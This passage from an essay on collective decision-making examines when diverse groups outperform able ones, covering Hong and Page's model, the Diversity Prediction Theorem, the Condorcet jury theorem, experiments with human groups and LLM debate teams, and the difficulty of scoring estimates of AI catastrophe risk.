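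The result also depends on the able group's head start of 0.5. If both groups had the same mean, the diverse group would lead at every level of error, although its lead would shrink as error grew. This is roughly the situation on Hong and Page's random circle, where ability barely carries over from one part of the problem to another. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* added a rising "stairway" of values to the random circle, which agents with the right step lengths could climb. Able groups then generally won, even though every agent still scored every point correctly. Random groups had a slight advantage only when the groups were large and the stairway needed many different step lengths.

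The table also assumes that both groups score equally well, but the diverse group may score less accurately. Gaus argued that people can only judge social arrangements close to the ones they know, and Page has accepted that nobody can invent a new arrangement and simply know its value. A diverse group will put forward proposals far from most members' experience, so its members may make larger errors in judging them. If the able group's error were 1 and the diverse group's were 2, the able group would win by 0.84 to 0.69, although the diverse group would be ahead if both had an error of 1.

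This analysis concerns a single choice from a fixed list. In Hong and Page's relay, the group searches again from whatever it has just accepted, so it may build on a bad choice or recover from it. The formula doesn't determine which is more likely.

### Searching with imperfect evaluation

Knudsen and Levinthal (2007) model that kind of search in organisations in *Two Faces of Search*, which separates coming up with alternatives from evaluating them. They observe that formal models of learning had taken seriously the limits on how people find alternatives but largely ignored the limits on how they evaluate them, although people are likely to evaluate imperfectly. They model individuals who make errors of evaluation and ask how different organisational structures combine their judgments. The rules in the four-solution example, from "any member may move the group" to "all must agree", are simple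 structures of this kind.

A surprising result of this line of work is that some error can be useful. Baumann and Martignoni (2011), in *Evaluating the New*, simulated firms that each made eight yes-or-no choices. In each period, a firm looked at one alternative that differed from its current position in a single choice, and adopted it if it seemed better. The firms overrated or underrated every new alternative by a fixed amount, and learned its true value once they had adopted it. The simulation ran on 5,000 landscapes for up to 500 periods.

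After five periods, the firms that scored accurately were ahead. By the end, on complex and stable landscapes, firms that slightly overrated new alternatives had overtaken them. An accurate firm climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if it is low. A slightly over-optimistic firm sometimes accepts a worse position by mistake, which can move it off a low peak towards a higher one. Firms with a large bias did very badly because they kept abandoning good positions for worse ones. Accurate scoring was best on simple landscapes and on landscapes that changed every few periods.

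When random errors changed from period to period, the best firms still reached between 94% and 96% of the highest possible value, however large the errors were. But the larger the errors, the more cautious a firm had to be about new alternatives to do this well. Firms did perform worse when they made errors in setting up their way of evaluating alternatives and never corrected them.

In Hong and Page's model, a group escapes from a low peak because another member searches differently, whereas Baumann and Martignoni's firms escape because they occasionally misjudge a position's value. Small errors therefore seem able to substitute for diversity to some extent. This depends on the firms learning a position's true value as soon as they move to it. A group that never learned true values could not tell which of its errors had helped.

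More recent models give firms several candidates to compare. Almirall and Tucci's *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) simulates firms that first search by themselves and copy practices from elsewhere when they get stuck. Some copy one successful firm, while others draw on a catalogue of practices common to many successful firms. Firms that adopted practices from the catalogue without evaluating which ones suited them never did better than firms that copied a single competitor.

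Firms that evaluated the candidates gained, even when their evaluations were quite noisy. The gain disappeared only when the evaluations were unrelated to the true value. Comparing more than about eight candidates added little. When only a minority of firms could evaluate, the average across all firms still rose, but the benefit went to that minority. A deliberating group differs because it adopts one answer for everybody, so a few good judges lose the benefit of their judgment if the others outvote them, as happens to agent 1 when agents 2 and 3 both prefer c.

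Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, draw a distinction that helps explain the noisy-score example. Diversity among the people searching can replace individual ability, as Hong and Page found, but diversity among the options is useful only to someone who can evaluate them. If every option improved by the same amount, the chooser would be better off but would gain no more than before from comparing them. Wider differences between the options make comparison more valuable. In the formula above, μ is what a group gets without any judgment, and the rest is what it gains by choosing well.

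They tested this with 100 simulated firms that each made 48 yes-or-no choices over 400 rounds. Reducing the differences between firms to the model's lowest level lowered the best result found by any firm about thirteen times as much as drawing shared practices from random firms instead of top performers did. In this respect the model supports Hong and Page. But performance fell in another test, where every firm had to adopt the most widely supported practice instead of relying on its own evaluation.

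The rule did harm because a practice that suits one firm may not suit another. Two firms in this model can score the same practice differently and both be right, and the disagreement doesn't hurt either of them because each can act on its own score. People who have to choose a single policy for everyone can't each act on their own score.

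## Recognising a right answer and estimating an unknown quantity

In all of these models, whoever chooses a proposal gets some information about how good it is, either from a rough score beforehand or from its results soon afterwards. For many questions, neither is available. If three people put the chance of a war next year at 2%, 10% and 30%, none of them can show the others that one number is better, and they learn nothing about a number's accuracy by adopting it.

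A recognisable answer is one that people can tell is correct, or better than the alternatives, once they see it. In an estimation task, people judge an unknown quantity or event and can't check their judgment until its resolution, the later event or measurement that shows how good the judgment was. Hong and Page's agents work only with recognisable answers, since each agent can read the value of any point it looks at.

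### Five cases

Engineers can usually recognise the better of two engine designs. If they disagree about which engine is more efficient, they can run both on a test bench. Before anybody has built the engines, though, they can only predict the result. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) treats a similar question as a prediction task, suggesting that a car company could let its engineers bet on which of two vehicle designs will prove more durable.

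A mathematical proof is the clearest case of an answer that can be recognised as right. Finding one can take decades, but a reader who knows the field can check it step by step. Mercier and Landemore argue in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* that people reason best when they produce and evaluate arguments in discussion, and a proof is an argument that readers who can follow it need not take on trust. Most people can't follow a research-level proof, though, and have to rely on those who can. Until somebody finds a proof, a mathematician who gives a conjecture an 80% chance of being true is making an estimate, so a question that requires an estimate now may later have a recognisable answer.

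Guessing the weight of an ox is a standard estimation task. About 800 people did this at a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, and the statistician Francis Galton wrote about their guesses the following year. The median guess, according to *The wisdom of the crowd and prediction markets*, was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Someone who heard a guess of 1,207 pounds could not have known it was nearly right without weighing the ox, which would have made guessing unnecessary.

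A criminal verdict is harder to classify. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, go through the evidence in *Twelve Angry Men*. One juror produces a knife just like the supposedly rare murder weapon, which he bought cheaply near the court. Another grew up in a slum and knows how people handle such knives, which makes the eyewitness's account less plausible. The jurors then recall marks on the witness's nose, which suggest that she normally wears glasses. All the jurors can judge these points as soon as somebody makes them, so they can all come to see that the prosecution hasn't proved its case. However, they can only estimate whether the young man did it. A later confession or DNA test sometimes settles that question, but often it is never settled.

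The last case comes from Landemore (2009), in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*. Some friends lost in a forest agree to stay together but differ on whether to walk north or north-west, so they vote, and north wins. Landemore asks why the minority should go along with this. Fairness can't be the whole reason, because a coin toss would be just as fair. She answers that the majority is more likely to be right. The friends are estimating, because none of them can see the way out when they vote. If one of them climbed a tree and saw a road, she could point to it, and they would have no reason to vote.

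### When a group should stop talking

Landemore and Page (2015), in *Deliberation and disagreement*, argue that consensus is the ideal outcome of discussion in pure problem solving. In prediction, they argue, a group generally shouldn't make consensus the condition for stopping, and probably shouldn't want it as an outcome either. The group may do better to stop while its members still disagree, which they call "positive dissensus", and then combine the members' separate predictions.

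Estlund and Landemore explain that agreement among problem solvers can be a "marker" of truth, because it indicates that nobody knows or can construct a better idea. This fits the Hong–Page model, where every search ends in agreement. However, agreement is a reliable marker only if the solvers score proposals correctly. The two engineers who both ranked designs by cheapness agreed on the worst one.

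With predictions, logic and evidence may support several models of the world about equally well. Argument will then not settle the matter, so if the group agrees anyway, it probably does so for some other reason. Critics of consensus have suggested that members may feel pressure to agree, settle on a compromise, or talk each other further into what they already believed.

In the 2009 paper, Landemore divides the work in a similar way, with majority rule in place of positive dissensus. She argues that deliberation can define a problem, gather information, produce options and discard bad arguments, whereas a vote counts good and bad judgments alike. But people rarely reach unanimity, and trying to reach it takes a long time. So a group should deliberate until it stops coming up with useful ideas, and then vote on which of the remaining options will turn out best.

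Landemore considers the objection that voting can't be a way of predicting in politics because nobody can verify the result. To know whether Barack Obama was the right choice in 2008, for example, one would have to rerun history with John McCain as president. She responds with the example of hikers lost in a forest. The way out is in a fixed place, and even if the hikers starve before they find it, an observer could say that they chose wrongly. A researcher could also send many groups into the forest with different decision rules and count how many got out. Nobody has such direct access to the right answer in politics, but she thinks people can tell to some degree, given enough time, whether an election or a policy was a mistake. She compares politics to guessing the number of beans in a jar that nobody can ever empty.

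This shows that a question can have a right answer that nobody can verify, which is enough for a vote to have some chance of finding it. It doesn't show how good that chance is. The forest experiment would work because many groups can face the same kind of forest, which provides a record of how they did. A group that votes once, on a question unlike any earlier one, has no such record, so the case for trusting its majority has to rest on assumptions about its members.

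Landemore also answers the objection that voters, unlike hikers, want different things. In the American election of 1800, the choice was between an agrarian and a commercial future. A farmer had an interest in the agrarian one but couldn't be sure which would serve his children better, so his vote was partly a prediction. She accepts that real votes mix predictions with preferences, and that this may be why majority rule does worse in practice than in theory. Combining predictions makes sense only if people are predicting the same thing.

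### The Diversity Prediction Theorem

Page's case for diversity in prediction relies on a different theorem from the one about searching groups. Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i's estimate is sᵢ, and the average of all the estimates is c. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from the average and the average's own distance from the truth:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

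Squaring both sides gives

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)².

Now take the average over all n people. The middle term disappears, because the distances from an average always add up to zero. What remains is

average of (sᵢ − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − c)² + (c − θ)²,

or, rearranged,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance.

Page calls the variance "prediction diversity" and the whole equation the Diversity Prediction Theorem. He applies it to seven published forecasts of the first twelve picks in the 2005 NFL draft, in which American football teams take turns to choose new players. The forecasters' squared errors ran from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. The variance was 102.9, so the squared error of the averaged forecast was 137.3 − 102.9 = 34.4, lower than any single forecaster's. Page points out that the averaged forecast won't always beat every forecaster.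 Its squared error is only guaranteed not to exceed the forecasters' average squared error. In the slides *Diverse Teams*, Page gives the corresponding figures for Galton's ox as 2 = 5,410 − 5,408. The typical guess was about 74 pounds out, but the high and low errors almost exactly cancelled.

The three forecasts of a war, which average 14%, illustrate what the theorem does not settle. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

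| | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the 2% forecast | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| Squared error of the 10% forecast | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Squared error of the 30% forecast | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Average squared error | 0.0335 | 0.7535 |
| Variance | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| Squared error of the 14% average | 0.0196 | 0.7396 |

The equation holds in both columns, as it would for any three numbers. Nobody has to recognise a good forecast or accept anybody else's, because the group only averages the forecasts. The variance is the same in both columns, but the group's error is nearly forty times larger in one than in the other. The variance is the only one of these figures that the forecasters can work out in advance. From it they can tell how much better the average will do than the typical member, but not whether either will be close to the truth.

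The average also does worse than the 2% and 10% forecasters if there is no war, and worse than the 30% forecaster if there is one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to using the equation to argue for modesty, the view that people should give up their own estimates in favour of the group's. I think the objection is right, because the theorem compares the average with a member picked at random, and someone with good reason to think she is better informed than the others isn't a random member.

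The theorem also doesn't show that a group should stop short of agreement. Suppose the three forecasters keep talking until they all say 14%. The variance falls to zero and the average squared error falls by the same amount, so the group's own error doesn't change. Agreement changes the group's error only if it moves the average. If the other two defer to a confident colleague at 2%, the group's squared error rises to 0.9604 if war comes and falls to 0.0004 if it doesn't. If instead the forecaster at 30% tells the others about a report they haven't read, they should probably move towards her. So Landemore and Page's advice needs the premise that people who aim for agreement on a prediction tend to reach it more by deferring or conforming than by learning from each other. That premise is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology that the equation doesn't support.

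### More diversity with the same accuracy?

Page concludes from the theorem that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability" and calls this a mathematical fact. The two terms have equal weight in the equation, but Romaniega objects that nobody can change one and hold the other fixed, because both depend on the same estimates. When a group replaces a member to gain diversity, its average error usually changes too, and the equation doesn't determine which change will be larger. In his example, two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. The diversity of their estimates rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the squared error of their average estimate also rises, from about 0.0025 to about 0.1056.

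The same thing can happen to the three forecasters. If someone who says 60% replaces the one who says 30%, the variance rises from 0.0139 to 0.0659, nearly five times its earlier value. The average forecast becomes 24%, and its squared error rises from 0.0196 to 0.0576 if there is no war, but falls from 0.7396 to 0.5776 if there is one. The forecasters can see that they have become more diverse, but they can't tell in advance whether this has helped.

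Romaniega also argues that ability and diversity affect the worst case differently. The group's squared error can't exceed the average squared error, so better individuals lower the limit on how wrong the group can be. Diversity tends to raise that limit. The group's squared error can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the variance, and a very diverse group must contain people who are badly wrong.

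He slightly overstates the point when he says that increasing diversity never lowers this limit. If two people both say 0.7 when the truth is 0.5, and one of them changes to 0.4, diversity rises from zero to 0.0225 but the average squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. His claim is true if the new diversity exceeds the old average squared error.

Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page says that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its average error is large and its diversity small. But under the equation, a crowd is badly wrong whenever its average error is much larger than its diversity, however large the diversity is. Landemore similarly writes in the 2009 paper that a crowd goes systematically wrong only if it lacks both accuracy and diversity.

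Page has made the point correctly elsewhere, as Romaniega acknowledges. In *The Diversity Bonus*, he considers how to choose three students to make a prediction together. Choosing the three most accurate would ignore diversity. Choosing the three most diverse "makes even less sense", he writes, because a group can be that diverse only if its average error is even higher. He recommends searching all the possible groups for the one whose diversity comes closest to its average error. That is the group whose joint prediction has the smallest error, so only someone who already knows how the students did on questions with known answers can follow this advice.

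### Yes-or-no questions

When the hikers vote between two directions, there is nothing to average. The corresponding result for votes is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right about a question with two possible answers, that the voters' errors are independent, and that everyone votes sincerely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

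Landemore illustrates this with voters who are each right 51% of the time. If six out of ten choose the same answer, it is 52% likely to be right, and if 600 out of 1,000 do, it is almost certain to be. Both figures assume that the two answers were equally likely to begin with. Before the vote, the chance that the majority will be right is about 74% for 1,001 such voters and 98% for 10,001. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, those chances fall to 26% and 2%, so a large group can be much less reliable than any one of its members.

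She also describes a "miracle of aggregation", in which one hiker knows the way and the others guess. If the guesses split evenly, the one informed vote decides. But random guesses often don't split evenly. With one informed hiker and ten who guess, the majority is right about 62% of the time. That is still better than letting a random hiker choose, which gives about 55%, or tossing a coin.

Critics find independence the hardest condition to accept, since people read the same news and talk to each other. Landemore prefers Page's account because it replaces independence with a tendency for people to err in different places. In an example she adapts from Page, three voters judge whether presidential candidates will be competent. There are 16 types of candidate, combining four levels of social progressiveness with four of fiscal conservatism. She stipulates that the competent ones are at least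 moderately conservative on fiscal matters and at least a little progressive on social ones.

A Democrat looks only at social issues and is right about 10 of the 16 types. A Republican looks only at fiscal policy and is right about 14. An independent considers both, but misjudges the most progressive candidates, and is also right about 14. When the three vote, the majority is right about all 16, because no two of them are wrong about the same type.

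If a second Republican replaces the Democrat, the group is right about only 14. The weakest voter therefore helps the group more than a copy of a stronger one would. This is the closest parallel in prediction to the diversity-beats-ability result, and no voter has to recognise a good answer.

But the success depends on which candidates are competent, and Landemore says that she constructed the example to come out this way. If the Democrat's rule were the correct one, the Democrat would be right about all 16 types and the other two voters about 8 each. The majority would be right about 10, slightly fewer than the three voters' average of 10.7. So a majority can do worse than a randomly chosen member, which an average of estimates can't do when errors are squared. The voters would cast the same votes in both cases, so no one could tell from the votes which case they were in.

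### What estimation needs in place of shared scoring

Page, in another set of slides, gives a formula for how well an average can be expected to do:

expected squared error of the average = B² + (1/n) · Var + ((n − 1)/n) · Cov.

B is the forecasters' average bias, or how far they tend to be too high or too low. Var is the average variance of their errors, and Cov is the average covariance between two forecasters' errors, which is positive if they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. As n grows, the Var term shrinks towards zero, but the other two don't.

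Suppose each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the average of 100 forecasters typically misses by about one point. If the errors are unbiased but the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average misses by about seven points, and adding a million more people would hardly improve it. If the errors are independent but everyone leans five points too high, the average misses by about five.

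This preserves one part of the case for diversity. People with different information or different ideas of how the world works are more likely to be wrong in different directions, and when they are, combining their estimates removes some of the error. A less able person can be worth including for this reason, as the Democrat was.

Hong and Page's agents take turns improving a solution and never accept a worse one, which protects the group from its weak members. Forecasters estimating an unknown quantity can't work this way, and their average includes every estimate, even the bad ones. They can still correct each other's facts and arguments before they give their numbers, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone which to leave out.

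Estimation therefore doesn't need shared scoring, but it does require that the forecasters know something relevant and that their errors largely offset one another. Page gives an example where forecasters lack the relevant knowledge. A car company's engineers could do well at predicting which design will last longer, but he thinks a market among them would probably fail to predict which cars will sell, because engineers know little about consumer trends. The company can suspect this problem beforehand because it knows what engineers do. Whether errors offset is harder to judge, because people can see errors only in forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

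## Experiments on when groups accept a correct answer

Psychologists have tested for decades whether a correct answer wins once one member of a group proposes it. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out the conditions under which it should. They called an answer "demonstrable" when someone who has it can prove it to the rest of the group, and they listed four requirements:

- The members share a system of concepts for the problem, such as the rules of arithmetic.
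- They have enough information to solve it. A single equation with two unknowns fails here, however good the members are at algebra.
- Members who haven't found the answer can recognise it when somebody proposes it.
- The member who has found it has the ability, time and motivation to show the others why it is right.

Hong and Page's agents can each read the value of a point for themselves, but people have to show each other that an answer is correct, and they may not try. In the University of Kansas's *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the business professor Nate Meikle remarks that a member may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer. He concluded from his research that groups decide better when their members are better able to prove their own proposals and recognise correct ones from others. So whether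 an answer is demonstrable depends on the people as well as on the question.

In another respect, the model requires more than Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, which cover only a correct answer and not the smaller improvements that a relay depends on.

### From "truth wins" to "majority wins"

Group tasks range from those with a provable answer, like arithmetic, to matters of judgment, like how much a court should award for an injury. Laughlin and Ellis proposed that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer members need to have it before the group adopts it. The table shows three patterns that psychologists look for. The last column assumes that each member has a 40% chance of finding the answer alone.

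| Pattern | The group is right if | Chance that a group of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | at least one member has the answer | 92% |
| Truth-supported wins | at least two members have it | 66% |
| Majority wins | at least three members have it | 32% |

The same five people can therefore form a group that does much better than its typical member or somewhat worse. Experimenters measure how often people are right alone, calculate figures like these, and see which pattern best matches what real groups do.

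*Collective Versus Individual Induction* reports an experiment in which people had to work out the rule behind a set of examples. Groups of four found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four people working separately. This is what "truth-supported wins" predicts, since the second-best of four is right only when at least two of them are. The groups did as well as the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence didn't support. The difference makes sense because any member can refute a rule by pointing to one counterexample, but no number of fitting examples proves a rule. Groups may be better at rejecting bad proposals than at recognising the right one.

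*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) considers panels of AI models that decide how to settle bets on real events, a job that can involve both kinds of task. A football match has an official result, so one panellist who has it should be able to convince the rest. When a bet turns on an ambiguous political event, the panel may agree only because its members share biases.

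### Puzzles with a proof

In the largest recent experiment on provable answers, Mercier and Claidière (2021, *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*) gave one of several questions to 1,958 visitors, in 33 groups, at a science festival in 11 French towns. People thought alone for five minutes and then talked to whoever was sitting next to them, writing down their current answer every minute.

In one of the puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at John, who isn't, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. It is tempting to reply that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married, and few people find the correct argument, though almost anyone can check it once they see it.

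The share of people with the right answer to this puzzle rose from 12% before the discussion to 84% afterwards. On a price puzzle, it rose from 41% to 91%. Across the two puzzles, only 2 of the 13 groups had a correct majority before the discussion, and all 13 had one afterwards.

Each person had at most eight neighbours. With 12% right at the start and the solvers scattered at random, there was about a 68% chance that a given person or at least one neighbour had the answer. If only the original solvers had convinced others, no more than about 68% should have ended up right. In fact 84% did, which suggests that people who had just understood the argument explained it to others, or that some worked it out while talking.

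An earlier experiment by Claidière and two colleagues, which Mercier and Claidière summarise, makes it less likely that people were simply copying a neighbour who seemed sure. In groups of 11 to 25, some people could discuss a puzzle with their neighbours and others could only see their neighbours' answers. Performance improved faster among those who could talk, which suggests that seeing the right answer helps less than hearing why it is right.

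This is the best evidence that people can do what Hong and Page's agents do, at least for short proofs. Members who can't follow a proof may go with the majority instead. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had small teams of language models solve logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. Anyone can check a solution against what the characters say. Debate raised the share of individual models that were right from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four characters, and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight.

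But models that started in a wrong majority seldom corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its teams. Models that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models can't judge how good an argument is. Newer models would no doubt solve these puzzles more easily, but any group can face a problem that is too hard for most of its members to check.

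### Questions that nobody in the room can check

Someone who knows how many lifts the Empire State Building has usually can't prove it to the rest of the group. Mercier and Claidière asked some groups this question (the answer is 73) and asked others how many goals players scored in the 2010 World Cup (145). Discussion helped, but much less than it did with the puzzles. On the lift question, the average person's error fell from 55 to 48, and all six groups' average estimates moved closer to the correct answer.

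On the goals, the average person's error fell from 96 to 52, but the group average moved closer to the truth in two groups and further away in two. People gave up their extreme guesses, so the typical member improved while the group's average didn't. The three forecasters who talk until they all say 14% are in the same position.

Other experiments have found larger gains. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018), 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions and then discussed them in groups of five for one minute per question. Discussion made both the individuals' answers and the crowd's combined answer more accurate. According to the radio station WBGO (2018), the groups most often said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

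A later study recorded what such groups actually say. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put 500 people into online chatrooms in groups of four. They describe two ways in which a group might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower. The members could compare their first guesses and settle on something in the middle. Or they could reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys, that a storey is about 3.5 metres high, and that the tower must therefore be about 350 metres. (It is 324, or 330 with its newest antenna.)

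The agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on the study's scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of the same people's first guesses. Groups that broke the question into parts did better than groups that traded numbers, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). In a second study, the researchers told some groups to break questions into parts and others to combine their guesses, and breaking questions into parts worked better. In a third study, this method worked better when people used it together than alone.

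People in a chatroom can check some of the steps behind an estimate of 350 metres, even though they can't tell from the figure alone that it is nearly right. Everyone can check that 100 times 3.5 is 350, and anyone who knows that a storey is usually higher than 3.5 metres can say so.

### Small groups that forecast well

Forecasting should be harder still, because the answer doesn't exist yet. In *Democratic forecast*, Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of ordinary people to predict future events. People's predictions became significantly more accurate after they had discussed them and reached a consensus. The average of two groups' consensus forecasts was more accurate than the average of 100 individual forecasts.

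Averaging can't easily explain this. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) studied groups' average forecasts using five years of data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. As the title suggests, a group's average forecast is better than its members' usual forecasts. But if the groups in *Democratic Forecast* had only averaged their members' guesses, two agreed forecasts would have combined the views of just a handful of people, and they shouldn't normally have beaten the average of 100 people's guesses. The members probably learned something from each other.

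Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021), in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, also found that discussion helped. Volunteers forecast real geopolitical events alone, revised their forecasts after searching for news online, and then discussed them in groups. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The estimated error was 0.22 for the first forecasts and 0.24 after the search, so reading the news alone didn't help. It was 0.15 for the private forecasts people made after the discussion, and 0.12 for the forecasts they had to agree on.

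This is a difficulty for Landemore and Page's advice that groups making predictions shouldn't aim for consensus. But groups that follow the advice may lose very little accuracy. The median of each group's private forecasts was about as accurate as the consensus, so a group could talk, leave its disagreements unresolved and combine its members' forecasts afterwards.

These results count against a sharp line between recognisable answers and estimates if the line is supposed to divide whole tasks. A forecasting question can contain facts and arguments that people recognise as sound, and discussion spreads them through the group, but the group still can't check the number it settles on.

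### Does diversity help only when members can check?

If diverse groups win because their members can score each other's proposals, they should gain most on questions whose answers are easy to check. Experiments on people rarely vary ease of checking directly. Teams of language models are cheaper to run, and several 2026 studies of them come close to doing so.

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) compared teams built from one model with teams that mixed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A solution that breaks the limit is easy to spot and can easily be repaired by removing items. The other task was to find the largest possible set of numbers from 1 to 100 in which no three are evenly spaced, as 3, 7 and 11 are. A program can check this exactly, but a model has to search a great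 many combinations for an evenly spaced triple. The table shows how many of ten debates ended in a valid solution.

| Task | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Items under a weight limit | 2 | 10 |
| Numbers with no three evenly spaced | 6 | 0 |

This is what one would expect if the benefit of diversity depends on answers being easy to check. But there were only ten runs of each kind, and the two tasks also differ in other ways. When the teams used a different procedure, the advantage on the weight task almost vanished (2 valid solutions against 1).

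Another result in the paper doesn't fit the explanation well. When one copy of Gemini proposed a solution, a second reviewed it and a third revised it, the team produced valid solutions in 47% of runs on the weight task and 73% on the number task. When Gemini instead made several attempts and kept the best, it produced none on either task. So Gemini could repair the supposedly hard faults more often than the easy ones. The mixed teams may have failed on the number task because some of their members were bad at that kind of checking.

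Ann and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to Hong and Page's model, since a program scored every proposal and the team kept the best. With the models working independently on three tasks, mixed teams averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 and single-model teams 0.18. Nearly all of the gap came from one task, where GPT-4o gave the same simple, high-scoring answer every time and a mixed team gained by including GPT-4o. The difference on the other two tasks was very small. Even with a perfect scorer, diversity helped much only where one model had an answer that the others lacked.

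A much larger study seems to point the other way, because diversity beat ability on a task where nobody could check the answer but not on one where people normally can. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small and medium-sized models on questions with a definite answer, such as school mathematics, and on rough numerical estimates. On the questions with a definite answer, the best mixed team of five got 83.2% right, while its strongest member alone got 86.8%. On the estimates, a mixed team of five weaker models had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, against 1.80 for its best member.

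The reason is that these mixed teams voted without checking any answers, and a vote discards a correct answer that only one member has. In the same study, when a team grew from one copy of a model to thirty, the chance that at least one copy solved a school mathematics problem rose from 34% to 54%, but the accuracy of the team's most common answer hardly improved. A group that could recognise the right answer would have gained those 20 percentage points.

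The mixed team gained on the estimates because its members' errors partly cancelled, as expected from Page's formula for averages. Copies of one model gain little from averaging because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Debate among models doesn't reliably replace checking their answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), mixed teams of three small models that debated for three rounds were about one percentage point less accurate than a simple vote among nine independent answers from the same models. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that when mixed teams debated hard knowledge questions, more answers changed from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. But *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also found cases on knowledge questions where a weak or middling mixed team beat its best member by ten points or more.

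A little evidence also comes from people. Pescetelli and colleagues measured volunteers on 29 traits, from age and politics to reasoning style, and put them into groups of either similar or dissimilar people. In groups of about 25, the diverse groups' combined forecasts had roughly half the error of the similar groups' forecasts (0.09 against 0.17). In groups of about five, the similar groups did slightly better. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so they are only suggestive.

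On this evidence, diversity can improve estimates even when members cannot check the answers, provided that their errors differ enough. But checking does seem necessary for the gain that Hong and Page describe, in which a group keeps a good answer that only one member could find.

### The answer key

In all of these experiments, the researchers have the correct answer or will soon get it, whether that is a proof, the number of lifts, or the outcome of an event. Without it, they couldn't tell "truth wins" from "majority wins", because a group ends in agreement both when one correct member convinces four others and when four mistaken members wear down the fifth. The members themselves may not be able to tell which happened.

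The experiments can test shared scoring as a claim about human ability. They show that people can often recognize a correct answer when its proof is short, and that groups can fail to do so even when a proof exists. They can't measure this ability on a question that is never answered, because there is no known answer to compare with the group's verdict. The forecasting studies come closest, since participants couldn't check their answers at the time, but the researchers chose events whose outcomes would soon be known.

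Mercier and Claidière also asked two questions without a correct answer. One was how much money someone should get for losing a little finger at work, and the other was how much for finding out that a restaurant meal contained earthworms. These were meant as a comparison, since discussion could not move people towards a correct answer. The questions caused so many difficulties that the researchers put the results in a supplement and drew no strong conclusions.

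Mercier and Landemore think the results on logic puzzles partly carry over to politics, where measures such as growth and unemployment can give some idea of whether a policy worked. But the visitors to the science festival changed their minds because they could check an argument on the spot, whereas a government has to choose a policy long before the growth figures are available.

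## Whether anyone could recognise the right estimate of AI catastrophe risk

Growth figures eventually arrive, but a group estimating how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by some date, such as 2100, may never get a comparable figure. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) collects some well-known people's estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has put the chance at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton also said that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

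Could a varied group pick out the best of these numbers, as Hong and Page's agents pick out the better of two points on the circle? The argument that it couldn't goes like this:

1. The model works only if the members can score a candidate answer when somebody proposes it.
2. Here the candidate answers are probabilities of an event that has never happened, and nobody can score such a probability until the date has passed.
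3. People also disagree about which models to use, which past cases to compare with and what counts as a catastrophe, so they wouldn't score the answers alike.
4. The model therefore doesn't apply.

The conclusion is right for the original model, but the first premise is too strict for looser versions. A diverse group can still outperform a more able one when scores are noisy, so members don't need to score estimates perfectly, but they need a fairly reliable way to tell better ones from worse ones.

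### Scoring a probability

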